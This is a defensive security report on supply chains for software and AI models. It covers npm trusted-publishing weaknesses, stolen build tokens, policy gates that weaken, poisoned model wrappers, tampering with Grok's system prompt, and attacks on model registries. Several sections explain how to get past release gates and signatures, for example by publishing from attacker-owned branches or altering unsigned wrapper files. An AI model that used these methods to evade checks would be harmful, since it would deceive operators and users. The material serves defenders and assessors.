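6. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

Cloud providers use the same method to let build jobs into cloud accounts. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains that an attacker who knows every claim in a token still can't forge one, because the signature depends on the provider's key. The weak point is the rule for accepting tokens, which a person has to write. The login is only as strict as the claims that rule checks. A cloud rule that checked only that GitHub had issued the token would admit a job from any GitHub user.

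### A rule that matches too little

For a GitHub project, npm's form has fields for the owner, repository and workflow filename, plus an optional field for an environment, which is a named group of protections on GitHub. It has no field for the branch. Suppose an attacker steals the login of an engineer at the example company who can create branches but can't merge into the main one. The attacker creates a branch called "tmp-1", adds a malicious workflow under the usual filename, and runs it.

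| Claim | Genuine release job | Attacker's job | Does npm's rule check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | acme/chat-client | acme/chat-client | Yes |
| Workflow file | release.yml | release.yml, with different contents | Yes, but only the name |
| Branch | main | tmp-1 | No |
| Environment | release | None | Only if the maintainer filled in the field |

If the environment field is blank, npm accepts both jobs. Requiring a second engineer to approve changes to the main branch doesn't stop the attacker, because the attacker never changes that branch.

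Attackers used this method against Red Hat's cloud services packages on 1 June 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches and publish more than 30 packages containing a worm. The provenance was valid and recorded those branches, but nobody checked the branch information (Proulx, 2026).

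Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* attributes the attacks to the environment field, which many projects leave blank. It is the only optional field that npm checks against the job's token. If a project enters "release" there, and GitHub lets only jobs on the main branch use that environment, an attacker's job on another branch can't publish. GitHub refuses to run the job if it requests the environment, and npm rejects its token if it doesn't, because the token lacks the environment claim.

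This doesn't help if the attacker can push to the main branch. On 9 September 2026, an attacker did so through the account of a maintainer of dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker first edited the workflow so that any push to the main branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, a second edit let the workflow publish without anyone present. The malicious version was the latest release for about 35 minutes. An alert on the first edit would have given the maintainer 14 minutes to react. An environment that also required a person's approval would have forced the attacker to take a second step, though not necessarily to use a second account.

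Since September 2026, npm has let a package have several publishing rules. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) describes them as independent and additive, so a job has to satisfy only one, and every extra rule gives an attacker another way in. If a company keeps a strict rule for stable releases and a loose one for test versions, and both allow direct publishing, an attacker can use the loose one to publish a version that looks stable.

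Attackers also change or add access rules. The wfx-loot campaign, which began on 10 November 2026, used stolen GitHub credentials to plant malware in tens of thousands of repositories, and the malware ran in more than 1,800 of them. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), it could change the rule on an Amazon cloud role to accept any Amazon account. It could also add a rule in Microsoft's cloud that let workflows in the compromised repository log in. Both changes still work after the victim replaces every token.

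PyPI now shows users a warning when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, according to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026). The warning can also appear when a project has only moved or changed its name. It would probably not have appeared in a case like Red Hat's, where the repository and the workflow's filename matched the publishing rule.

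### The npm flaw: a name with a new owner

A rule can also become wrong without anybody editing it. In 2026, Bloom Security found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name, such as "acme/chat-client". The identity token also includes a permanent number that GitHub gives each repository, but npm did not check it.

If the maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could register it, add a workflow with the expected filename and request a token from GitHub. Because the token would be genuine and the name would match, npm would let the attacker publish new versions of the maintainer's package, with valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package of its own.

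Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports Bloom's count of more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. Bloom has not published the list, so outsiders can't check the count, and Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that a package was exposed only if the named repository had never published a version of it, so the exposed rules were ones that someone had set up but not used.

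Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. According to npm's documentation, a new rule now expires unless it completes a successful publication within two days. That first publication binds the rule to the repository's "immutable identity". GitHub did not make clear in its statement to Help Net Security whether it had also bound older rules already in use.

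npm's rules for CircleCI, another build platform, already used permanent identifiers for the organisation and project. For GitLab, Bloom says npm's rules have the same weakness as the GitHub ones. Anyone who writes such a rule for a cloud account should use the permanent number where the service allows it, and remove the rule before deleting the repository.

### Stolen tokens

npm's documentation describes the tokens in trusted publishing as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". The TanStack attack in May 2026 showed otherwise.

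SLSA (2026) breaks that attack into three steps. The attacker opened a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code inside the trusted repository. The code then planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs share. When the genuine release job restored the cache, the malicious code ran inside it, read the identity token from memory and published directly to npm. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes TanStack's statement that "No npm tokens were stolen", which was true because the attacker had taken GitHub's identity token and exchanged it for permission to publish.

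The publishing rule can't distinguish the release job from malicious code running inside it. Separating the build and publishing jobs helps only if the build job can't request an identity token. npm also advises projects never to use caches in release builds.

Short-lived logins for people are vulnerable too. npm revoked its old permanent tokens in December 2025 and now normally issues sessions of about two hours. But *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which a fake email tricked a maintainer into giving away a password and a one-time code. A two-hour session obtained this way would still give an attacker plenty of time to upload malware. In June 2026, according to GitHub, npm began making high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. This gives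 the real owner time to notice a takeover, but only if the attacker needs to take one of those steps.

### When the provider itself fails

The best-known example of forged logins comes from the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into many networks through SolarWinds' software. In some of them, they stole the private key that the organisation's login server used to sign assertions, which are statements to a cloud service of who has logged in. With the key, the attackers could write an assertion for any employee and read that person's email. They needed no password or second factor, because only the login server checked those.

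When an attacker uses a forged assertion, the cloud service logs a login that the login server never handled, so the login server has no matching entry. A company that keeps both logs can look for this mismatch. The victims of the 2023 attack that used a stolen Microsoft consumer key could not, because they had no login server of their own.

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity provider, that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's accounts. Microsoft's services used undocumented tokens to act on behalf of users, and an older programming interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. So Mollema could request a token in his own test account and use it to act as an administrator at another organisation. The tokens lasted 24 hours, nobody could revoke them,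 and the victim's login rules did not apply. The victim's logs recorded changes made this way, but not the reading of data.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within days. In August it also stopped customers' applications from requesting such tokens for the old interface. Microsoft said it had found no sign of abuse in its own records. Customers mostly cannot check this, because their logs would not have shown an attacker who only read data.

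The Entra flaw was a wrong rule inside the provider, and no customer could have prevented it, but customers can limit how much depends on one provider. In the example company, an Entra administrator might be able to reset the login of everyone who can sign, push or approve. If release approval needs a physical key registered directly with the release system, an attacker who controls Entra still has to defeat that system. The drawback is that the company has another set of logins to manage and must remember to remove them when somebody leaves.

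### Accounts for software agents

AI agents that write code need an account, and the quickest way to provide one is to give them a person's token, as LiteLLM did with an owner's. These tokens tend to be too powerful because they carry all the rights the person has collected over the years. They also last too long, because nobody wants an agent to stop overnight until someone logs in. If an agent and an engineer share an account, the audit log can't show which of them made a change, and an investigator has to rely on the engineer's memory.

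An agent that proposes changes needs to read a few repositories, create branches and open pull requests. It doesn't need to merge, approve, publish or change permissions. It usually doesn't need to edit workflow files either, which GitHub treats as a separate permission for apps. The company can register the agent as an app with its own identity and a list of repositories, and GitHub will issue it tokens that expire after an hour. Whatever stores the app's private key still needs protection, because anyone who has the key can request more tokens.

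Agents that run on an engineer's laptop are harder to separate from the engineer's credentials. Based on several dozen organisations, Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them. The figure deserves some caution because Bloom sells security products, but even one malicious package can read whatever credentials the engineer has left on the machine. The malware in the TanStack campaign also added itself to Claude Code's startup settings, so it ran again each time the engineer opened the tool. Running the agent in a separate environment, without the engineer's publishing and cloud credentials, removes most of what such malware could steal.

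### When two approvals are independent

Giving agents their own accounts brings back the problem of one person controlling two accounts. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but an engineer can approve one that an agent opened on her instructions. The company has to count whoever directed the agent as an author and require approval from someone else.

Two approvals are independent if an attacker who has obtained the first is no closer to the second. This is rarely quite true. Suppose, for illustration, that one approver's login has a 2% chance of compromise in a year, and that an attacker who has it gets the second approver's login 30% of the time, perhaps through a shared build platform. The chance of losing both is:

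2% × 30% = 0.6%

If an owner account can switch the rule off and has a 1% chance of compromise, the total risk rises to about 1.6%, most of it from that account. Making the two approvers perfectly independent, with a joint risk of 0.04%, would lower the total only to about 1.04%. The company should deal with the owner's override first.

An organization has to keep an override so that someone can repair a broken rule, but it can put the final approval in a different system from the one the owner controls. LiteLLM's device rule lacked this separation.

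npm now offers an approval step outside GitHub. In staged publishing, the release job uploads a version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it on npm with a second factor. The identity token of a build job can't give this approval. The TanStack worm could still have uploaded its 84 versions under such a rule, but a maintainer would have had to approve them. An attacker with full control of a maintainer's npm account could still approve a release or loosen the rule, so the GitHub owner and the npm approver should be different people with separate logins.

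The approver also needs something independent to check. If she sees only a version number and a green tick, she can confirm only that a release exists. She could compare the package with the commit it was supposedly built from, or at least ask the engineer listed as starting the release, by phone or in person, whether he did. Messages in the company's chat system are less reliable, because an attacker with the engineer's login may be able to answer them.

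Automated checks can't replace a second person's approval if anyone with an ordinary token can fake the results. The wfx-loot malware forged passing test results to satisfy branch protection. The branch protection rule should name the program that must report each result and reject reports from any other account.

Some maintainers distrust automated publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login the "most secure today" for many projects, meaning critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. This method involves a person in every release and has fewer hidden parts than a build platform. But the package is then built on the maintainer's laptop, where malware can change it before upload. An automated build with staged approval seems better for the example company, because a person still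 approves each release but the files aren't built on her laptop.

### Checks for an assessor

An assessor can test most of this in a few days with read access to the company's accounts and the help of an administrator.

| Check | How to run it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that bypass a second login step | List every token for source code, package registries and cloud accounts, with its rights and expiry date | One token can publish or change permissions without a person present |
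| Owner accounts in daily use | Read 30 days of the audit log for each owner | The owner writes code, uses command-line tools or lends the account to an agent |
| Login rules for build jobs | List the publishing rules and the cloud roles that accept outside logins | A rule names a repository the company no longer controls, or nobody knows who created it |
| Independence of approvals | For the last ten releases, ask who started each one, who approved it and who could have overridden the approval | One person, or one stolen login, was enough |
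| Emergency accounts | Use one in a planned exercise | It needs the normal identity provider, or nobody receives an alert |
| Time from leak to revocation | Report a harmless test token as leaked and time the response | Nobody knows who can revoke it |

For packages on npm, the command "npm trust list" shows a package's publishing rules, and another command revokes them. An assessor should also check what each token can do, because token names can be misleading. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces a token that can submit a version for approval but not publish it. The token can still move the tags that decide which version users get by default, so someone who steals it could make an old version with a known flaw the default. Tokens that skip the second factor can publish directly until January 2027, when npm plans to stop this, so an assessor should expect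 to find some before then.

Owners should use a second, ordinary account for daily work and use the owner account only to change settings, from a machine that runs no agents or unfamiliar packages. Any activity on the owner account is then unusual enough to trigger an alert. An attacker's actions are much harder to pick out if the owner also commits code from that account every day.

An emergency account lets administrators log in when the identity provider is down or under an attacker's control. It has to bypass the normal login, which makes it attractive to attackers. The company can keep the account's hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open, and alert several people whenever someone uses the account. At least one alert should go to a phone or email address that doesn't depend on the identity provider.

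Expiry dates are a poor substitute for fast revocation, because a 90-day token that leaks at a random moment has 45 days left on average. Noticing a leak is not enough if the credential stays valid, as LiteLLM's master key did. The assessor should time the whole process, from the first report to a failed login with the old token, and not accept a closed ticket as proof of revocation.

The order in which a company responds to a stolen token can also matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes malware in a package from Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, that monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen. In some circumstances, revoking a token could make the malware wipe the victim's home directory. If the company can reach the infected machine within minutes, it should disconnect the machine before revoking the token. If it can't, and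 the token can publish software, it should revoke the token anyway and restore the lost files from a backup.

Revocation also doesn't remove what a thief has already created with the token. After an attack like wfx-loot, the company has to search each affected cloud account for new access keys and altered login rules, and measure its response time up to the point when it has removed the last of them.

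## Policy configuration

Like login rules, the rules that decide what becomes of a release can stay altered after the company has revoked the token an attacker used to change them. A company usually keeps these rules in several systems with different owners:

| Rule | What it decides | Example of a loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | Which changes may enter the main version of the code | One required reviewer instead of two |
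| Promotion gate | Whether an artifact may move into a more trusted environment, such as production | A pass mark of 90 on a safety test instead of 95 |
| Admission rules | Which workloads the cluster starts | One more name on the list of accepted signers |
| Routing rules and feature flags | Which users get which version or function | 5% of customers sent to a model still in testing |
| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives | One added sentence |
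| Chat template | How the server arranges a conversation for the model | One altered line |
| Filter thresholds | How suspicious a question or answer must look before a filter blocks it | Blocking at a score of 0.99 instead of 0.80 |

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on for some or all users without a new release. Flags, prompts and thresholds are meant for changing a live service quickly, so edits to them may not get the review that a code change gets.

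### Why a changed rule attracts little attention

If an attacker alters a policy rule, every check still runs and passes, so nobody sees the signature error that altering a signed container image would cause.

The cluster policy that Fotiou and colleagues describe includes a list of authorized signers. It can also limit which registries images come from and how many known vulnerabilities they may have. If an attacker adds an account to that list and uses it to sign a malicious image, the image passes every check, and the results look the same as those of an ordinary release.

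A changed threshold is hard to detect. If somebody lowers the pass mark on a safety test from 95 to 90, a model that scores 91 will pass instead of fail. If the evidence store records only "passed, 91", an auditor can't tell that somebody lowered the pass mark.

According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, admission control takes place when someone creates, updates or deletes something in the cluster. A workload admitted while a rule was loosened, even for ten minutes, therefore keeps running after the rule is restored. The company has to regularly check running workloads, as well as new ones, against the current policy.

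### How gates weaken without an attacker

Exceptions often outlive their purpose because nothing breaks when they stay. LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule was supposed to be temporary, but it was still in force on the day of the October attack. Exceptions can also be too broad. If the example company exempts "chat-server" from the signature rule to release an urgent fix on a Friday, every later image with that name is also exempt. An exemption for a single digest, with an expiry date that the cluster enforces, covers only that fix.

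Some rules only report violations and don't block them. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* lists three possible actions when a workload breaks a rule: "Deny" refuses it, "Warn" sends a warning to whoever submitted it, and "Audit" adds a note to the audit log. DevOpsCube, a newsletter for system administrators, recommends starting each new rule with "Warn" to see which legitimate workloads it would block. This is good advice as long as somebody later switches the rule to "Deny", because until then the rule won't block a malicious workload, and the warning will go to the attacker who submitted it.

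A central rule can also have local exemptions. A Cisco guide explains how operators can use labels to choose which parts of a cluster a check applies to, and another label to exempt individual objects. A team that can edit those labels can exempt its own workload without changing the central rule. An assessor who reads only the rule will miss these exemptions, and should also ask for a list of everything the rule doesn't cover.

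A typing mistake can switch off a policy rule. According to the documentation of OKD, a version of Kubernetes, the cluster ignores errors in a policy, including misconfigurations and rules that don't compile, unless the policy's failure setting is "Fail". Kubernetes uses "Fail" for its built-in policies if the operator doesn't choose a setting. Gatekeeper, a widely used add-on that checks workloads against a company's rules, has the opposite default, according to Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*. When the cluster can't reach Gatekeeper, it lets workloads through and relies on a later audit to find those that break the rules.

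The action and the failure setting work together in the built-in policies, and "Fail" alone doesn't make a check fail closed:

| Action | Failure setting | Workload breaks the rule | Check ends in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Fail | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deny | Ignore | Blocked | Admitted |
| Warn | Fail | Admitted with a warning | Admitted with a warning |
| Warn | Ignore | Admitted with a warning | Admitted |

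Finally, an engineer can shorten the list of checks by declaring a lower risk class. The example company might require a safety evaluation and a second approval for high-risk releases, which together take two days, but only an automatic scan for low-risk ones. An engineer with a deadline could label the new assistant a low-risk internal tool, and a month later the company could open it to customers without the evaluation or second approval. The process would be safer if the release system determined the class from facts it can verify, such as whether customers can reach the service and whether it can read their records. Engineers could then raise the class but not lower it.

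### A promotion gate for models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate that an artifact must pass before a company uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate receives the artifact and two sets of claims about it. Training claims describe how the artifact was made, including the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware. Release claims give its name, digest and file format, whether it contains code, its scan and test results, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. A signature ties the training claims to the artifact's digest, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

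The gate works through its checks in this order:

1. It checks that the claims and the file have a permitted format, and rejects ways of loading a model that could run hidden code.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance, if there are any.
3. It scans the packages and the model file for malicious content.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security tools that watch the artifact run.

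The gate allows the artifact, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has looked at it. The gate writes a machine-readable record of each decision.

The policy includes a quarantine option because many public models arrive with little evidence. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no identified signer, and its format allows code to run when a program loads it. The gate scans the file, quarantines it, and records which claims are missing and how to fix the problem, such as by converting the model to a permitted format. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious software, it can load the model there. The gate then blocks the model if loading it causes unexpected network connections or new processes.

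This four-page position paper reports no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised dependency, malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. They would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate could score well on this measure even if its rules fire without stopping anything, so the admission outcomes, which they also plan to record, will be more informative. They also intend to measure delays, false alarms and how often people grant exceptions. A company can start counting exceptions now, and a rising number is an early sign that a gate is weakening.

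Tan and colleagues assume that the gate can enforce its policy and keep its logs, so they don't address what happens if someone edits the policy. An attacker who changed "quarantine" to "allow" for models without a signer would get the malicious model through, and the log would show a normal approval. The gate's protection also depends on who can release a model from quarantine, and it is weaker if that person is waiting to use the model.

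### Unsigned files around an intact model

A gate can only check the files it receives, and the program that wraps a model often arrives separately. This wrapper builds the prompt, sends it to the model and formats the answer, usually with settings from a configuration file. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested whether someone could change what users see by altering only the wrapper and configuration files. In their test, the wrapper changed the answer after the model produced it, whereas the chat-template attack that Fogel and colleagues studied works on the text the model reads.

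The tests covered fifteen language and vision models, including some available only through a commercial provider. They left the weights, training data and serving software unchanged. For ethical reasons, the altered wrapper made only harmless changes, mainly adding a visible banner to the answer. On the five models in the main test, the change appeared in the final output in 91% to 100% of cases.

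They then tried four partial defences: inspecting the configuration file, scanning the wrapper, filtering suspicious text, and signing the model but not the files around it. None reliably stopped the attack, and the altered output still appeared in 68% to 82% of cases. The exact figures need some caution, because signing only the model lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for one of the models, and it is hard to see why it would have any effect when the altered files were outside the signature.

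Ordinary quality tests would probably have missed the change as well. On six of the seven test sets, the model's score moved by less than two percentage points, because the scoring program extracted the answer and ignored the added text. The score dropped clearly only on image captions, where the program compared the whole text. A company that tests releases this way should also compare some complete answers as customers would see them.

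Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and its configuration, blocks the attack if the server verifies the bundle when it runs the model. They didn't measure this, but the argument is sound, since an altered file wouldn't match the signature. Signing doesn't help if the company signs a bundle that already contains the altered wrapper. This is a real danger because the paper's attacker publishes a useful-looking demo or wrapper and waits for developers to copy it.

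One defense for wrappers that people may edit after release is a small program that compares the live wrapper with a trusted digest before each answer and records which wrapper was in use. It blocked the altered version and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The program needs a clean copy for comparison, and somebody has to protect that copy.

The example company should therefore list every file its server reads between receiving a question and returning an answer. Some will be in the container image or the model directory, where an existing signature covers them. The rest may come from a configuration service or a database at startup, and the company needs to sign those separately.

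### The change to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or the name of a streaming service. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

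Users noticed within hours because the answers were out of place. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist who tried the chatbot herself, told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. This is a guess, but if the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have stayed in place much longer. Newsday (2025) reported that the public explanation came nearly two days after the change.

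It was xAI's second such case that year. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. Users reviewed the change only after it was live, and xAI removed it once they pointed it out. Babuschkin still told critics that "the system is working as it should", according to Fortune (2025).

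After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. On 7 July, an update to code that ran before Grok's model caused the chatbot to post antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). According to NDTV, xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

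xAI blamed the replies partly on certain instructions to Grok. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of these did not appear anywhere in the history of prompts that xAI had published. The company updated that public list by hand, so it could differ from what the servers were using. Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Everything known about the cause of these incidents comes from xAI, and outsiders could check only the answers and the published prompts.

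### Protecting the policy

The obvious starting point is version control with a required review, but the Grok case shows the limit of this approach. Review protects the copy in the repository, while the servers may load a different one. The program that loads a policy or prompt should therefore accept only files with a valid signature from the policy's owners. The public key for this check must not be in the policy, because anyone who could edit the policy could then replace the key.

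The company should also record the policy's digest with every decision, alongside the artifact's digest, the verdict and any errors. Suppose someone loosens the admission policy at 09:00 and restores it at 09:12, and three workloads are admitted in between. The policy file looks the same before and after, but the company can search for decisions made under the unfamiliar digest, find the three workloads and remove them. The server can also log the digests of prompts and wrappers with each answer, so that an investigator can tell which customers received answers under a bad prompt.

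Policy and releases need different owners. The worked example on sufficient sets gave one reason. A more ordinary one is that an engineer whose release is blocked by a gate has a strong incentive to adjust the gate, and will usually believe the release is fine. In a company too small for separate teams, the person who approves a policy change should at least have no release waiting on that change.

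An alert on every policy change soon becomes background noise. It is more useful to pick out the changes that loosen something. A new policy is looser than the old one if it admits anything that the old one refused:

admitted by new policy AND refused by old policy ≠ empty

No one can test every possible workload, but the company can replay a sample. It could keep the descriptions of its last 200 releases and 30 deliberately bad ones, such as an unsigned image and an image from an unknown registry, and run the old and new versions of the policy on all 230. If any result changes from "refuse" to "admit", the policy change needs a second approval and triggers an alert to someone outside the release team.

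This method misses any loosening of the policy that doesn't affect the test images. For example, if an attacker adds a new signer and no test image carries that signature, all 230 results stay the same. The company should also raise an alert whenever somebody changes the list of signers, the exemptions, the parts of the cluster that a rule covers, the action or the failure setting.

Testing the live gate helps catch failures that other checks miss. Once an hour, a program can submit a harmless unsigned image that the cluster should refuse. If the image starts, the gate isn't working, whether because of an attacker, a rule left on "Warn" or a typo. The test should run in each part of the cluster, because a local exemption affects only one part.

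An automatic comparison of two system prompts cannot show whether the new one is more dangerous, because prompts, unlike filter thresholds, have no looser or stricter direction. The sentence that hurt Claude Code's output in April 2026 only asked for shorter answers. The company should treat every prompt change as a release, with a second reviewer, a set of standard questions and a gradual rollout. This slows down urgent corrections, but reverting to an already approved prompt can be quick and is often enough in an emergency.

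### Failing closed and lost availability

Many admission checks run in a separate service, which the cluster calls through a webhook before admitting each workload. If this service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. If the cluster fails closed, meaning it rejects any workload it can't check, nobody can deploy during those hours. Copies of the assistant that are already running continue to answer customers, but the cluster can't replace one that crashes or add more when traffic rises.

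Cisco warns that if a check also covers Kubernetes' own components, one failed request can keep them from starting and eventually bring down the whole cluster. A policy service that runs inside the cluster may also block its own restart, because the cluster can't get its approval while it is down. Operators normally exempt these components, but the exemption gives an attacker a place to run an unchecked workload, so very few accounts should be able to create anything there.

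Failing open seems less disruptive than failing closed, but it lets an attacker who can overload the policy service, or who notices that it is down, deploy a workload unchecked. Without an attacker choosing the moment, about seven workloads a year would go unchecked if the example company deploys 20 a day, and in all likelihood none of them would be malicious. Someone with permission to edit the policy may not even need to remove a rule. According to Styra, which sells support for Open Policy Agent, an inefficient rule can make the policy engine exceed its time limit, so in a cluster that fails open, one slow rule could disable the others.

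Gatekeeper's later audit is poor protection against malware like that in LiteLLM 1.107.0, which began collecting credentials as soon as Python started. The malware may already have stolen the credentials by the time the audit finds the workload.

In its documentation, the hosting provider Thalassa Cloud recommends failing open if the operator can't guarantee that the webhook stays available. That makes sense for a test cluster without real customer data or valuable credentials. For production, the company should follow the provider's other advice and run several copies of the webhook service. If two copies are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about half a minute a year. The real figure will be higher, because a bad configuration change is likely to break both at once. Thalassa Cloud also suggests using Kubernetes' built-in policies where possible, since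 they don't need a webhook. They can require an image to have a digest, for instance, but verifying its signature still requires a separate service.

The company can reduce the impact of the remaining outages without failing open. The cluster could keep a local list of image digests already admitted under the current policy and let those images restart while the service is down. New images would have to wait. The company needs a way to remove digests from the list quickly, or the cluster could restart a newly blocked image during an outage. For an urgent fix, two people could approve a single digest for a few hours, and the cluster would alert the policy's owners.

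If some part of the cluster fails open, the company should at least know when. Styra describes a metric that counts the requests for which the policy engine returned an error instead of a decision. Any value above zero should raise an alert, and someone should recheck every workload that started in that period.

The same choice comes up when a filter on a model's answers takes too long. The server can send the answer unfiltered or withhold it. For the customer assistant, which can see account details, withholding the answer and offering to connect the customer with a person seems better. A tool that suggests titles for internal documents could reasonably send the answer anyway. The server's owner should make this decision in advance and test it by switching the filter off, because the software's default may be different.

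## Model registries and the download path

An admission policy can allow only the approved model to run, but the model registry determines which weights are delivered under that model's name. Servers usually fetch the weights at startup, after the cluster has admitted the workload. An attacker who controls the registry can therefore replace the model without changing the policy.

### A table of pointers

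A model registry is essentially a table of pointers. The registry of the company with the customer assistant might contain these rows:

| Name | Version | Stage | Location in storage | Recorded digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assistant | 11 | withdrawn | models/assistant/11 | 4e1c… |
| assistant | 12 | production | models/assistant/12 | 9b70… |
| assistant | 13 | testing | models/assistant/13 | c25f… |

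When a server starts, it asks for the production version of "assistant". The registry looks up version 12 and returns its location, and the server downloads whatever files are there. An attacker can interfere with this in five ways:

| Attack | What changes | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bytes | The files in models/assistant/12 | Their digest no longer matches | Storage that refuses to overwrite approved versions |
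| Move the pointer | The version that "production" means, or the location of version 12 | An entry in the registry's audit log | A separate right to move labels; deployment by digest |
| Alter the metadata | The recorded test scores or training data | The record differs from the signed attestation | Signing the metadata together with the digest |
| Claim an abandoned name | The owner of a public model's name | Downloads fail or redirect to another owner beforehand | The company's own copy of the model |
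| Exploit the registry's software | Possibly everything above | Perhaps nothing in the registry's own logs | Prompt updates; no access from the internet |

The recorded digest protects a server only if the server checks the downloaded bytes against it and the attacker can't edit the digest. Someone who can rewrite a model version's row in the registry can change the location and the digest together, and the check will still succeed. The company should keep another copy of the digest outside the registry, for example in the signed release record or the workload's description.

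If an attacker only moved a pointer, such as a tag, the company can point it back to the approved files, which are still in storage. The company needs a clean copy from somewhere else if the attacker overwrote the files. Storage that blocks overwriting prevents that loss, but it doesn't stop an attacker from moving a pointer, as one did with LiteLLM's container tags in October 2026.

### Registries that anyone can write to

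An attacker may not need a stolen login to replace files in a registry. *Silent Sabotage* (Oliveira and Fiser) describes a scan of the public internet by the security company Trend Micro, apparently from 2024, which found 8,817 container registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) also seemed to accept uploads.

The researchers inferred this from how the registries responded to different kinds of request, without uploading anything. An independent researcher they cite tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded at 3,719 (81%). This makes the Trend Micro estimate plausible, though the numbers may have changed a lot since.

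Trend Micro examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 480 AI-related images, compared with none in 2023. The images contained 1,453 different models. Some belonged to companies that sell traffic surveillance and face recognition systems to cities. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks, which has no built-in way to check who made a file or whether it has changed.

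In a controlled test, Oliveira and Fiser downloaded an image, altered the model inside it and uploaded the result to the registry. Only a cluster that specified the original image's digest would have rejected the altered image. The researchers recommend requiring a login even on test registries and blocking access from the public internet.

### Flaws in MLflow

MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and managing AI models, includes a model registry. Flaws that became public in 2026 allowed most of the attacks in the table above. Each has a CVE number, which identifies a publicly known vulnerability:

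| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2651 | Overwrite other users' files, including models | Up to 3.10.1, though the record is inconsistent |
| CVE-2026-2614 | Register any file on the server as a model version and read it | 3.9.0 and earlier |
| CVE-2026-69148 | Register another user's files as a model version and read them | Before 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-69146 | Change the recorded inputs of another user's run | 3.13.0 until 3.15.0 |
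| CVE-2026-64849 | Obtain the server's cloud credentials | Before 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-2635 | Log in as administrator with a default password | Before 3.16.1 |
| CVE-2026-116690 | Read files on the server | 3.10.0 to 3.16.1 |
| CVE-2026-116692 | Run code remotely | Before 3.17.0 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a flaw in MLflow that let users replace each other's models. When a user uploaded a large file in pieces, MLflow didn't check whether they had permission to write to that file. The record gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version but also lists 3.10.1 as affected, so a company should install a version newer than 3.10.1.

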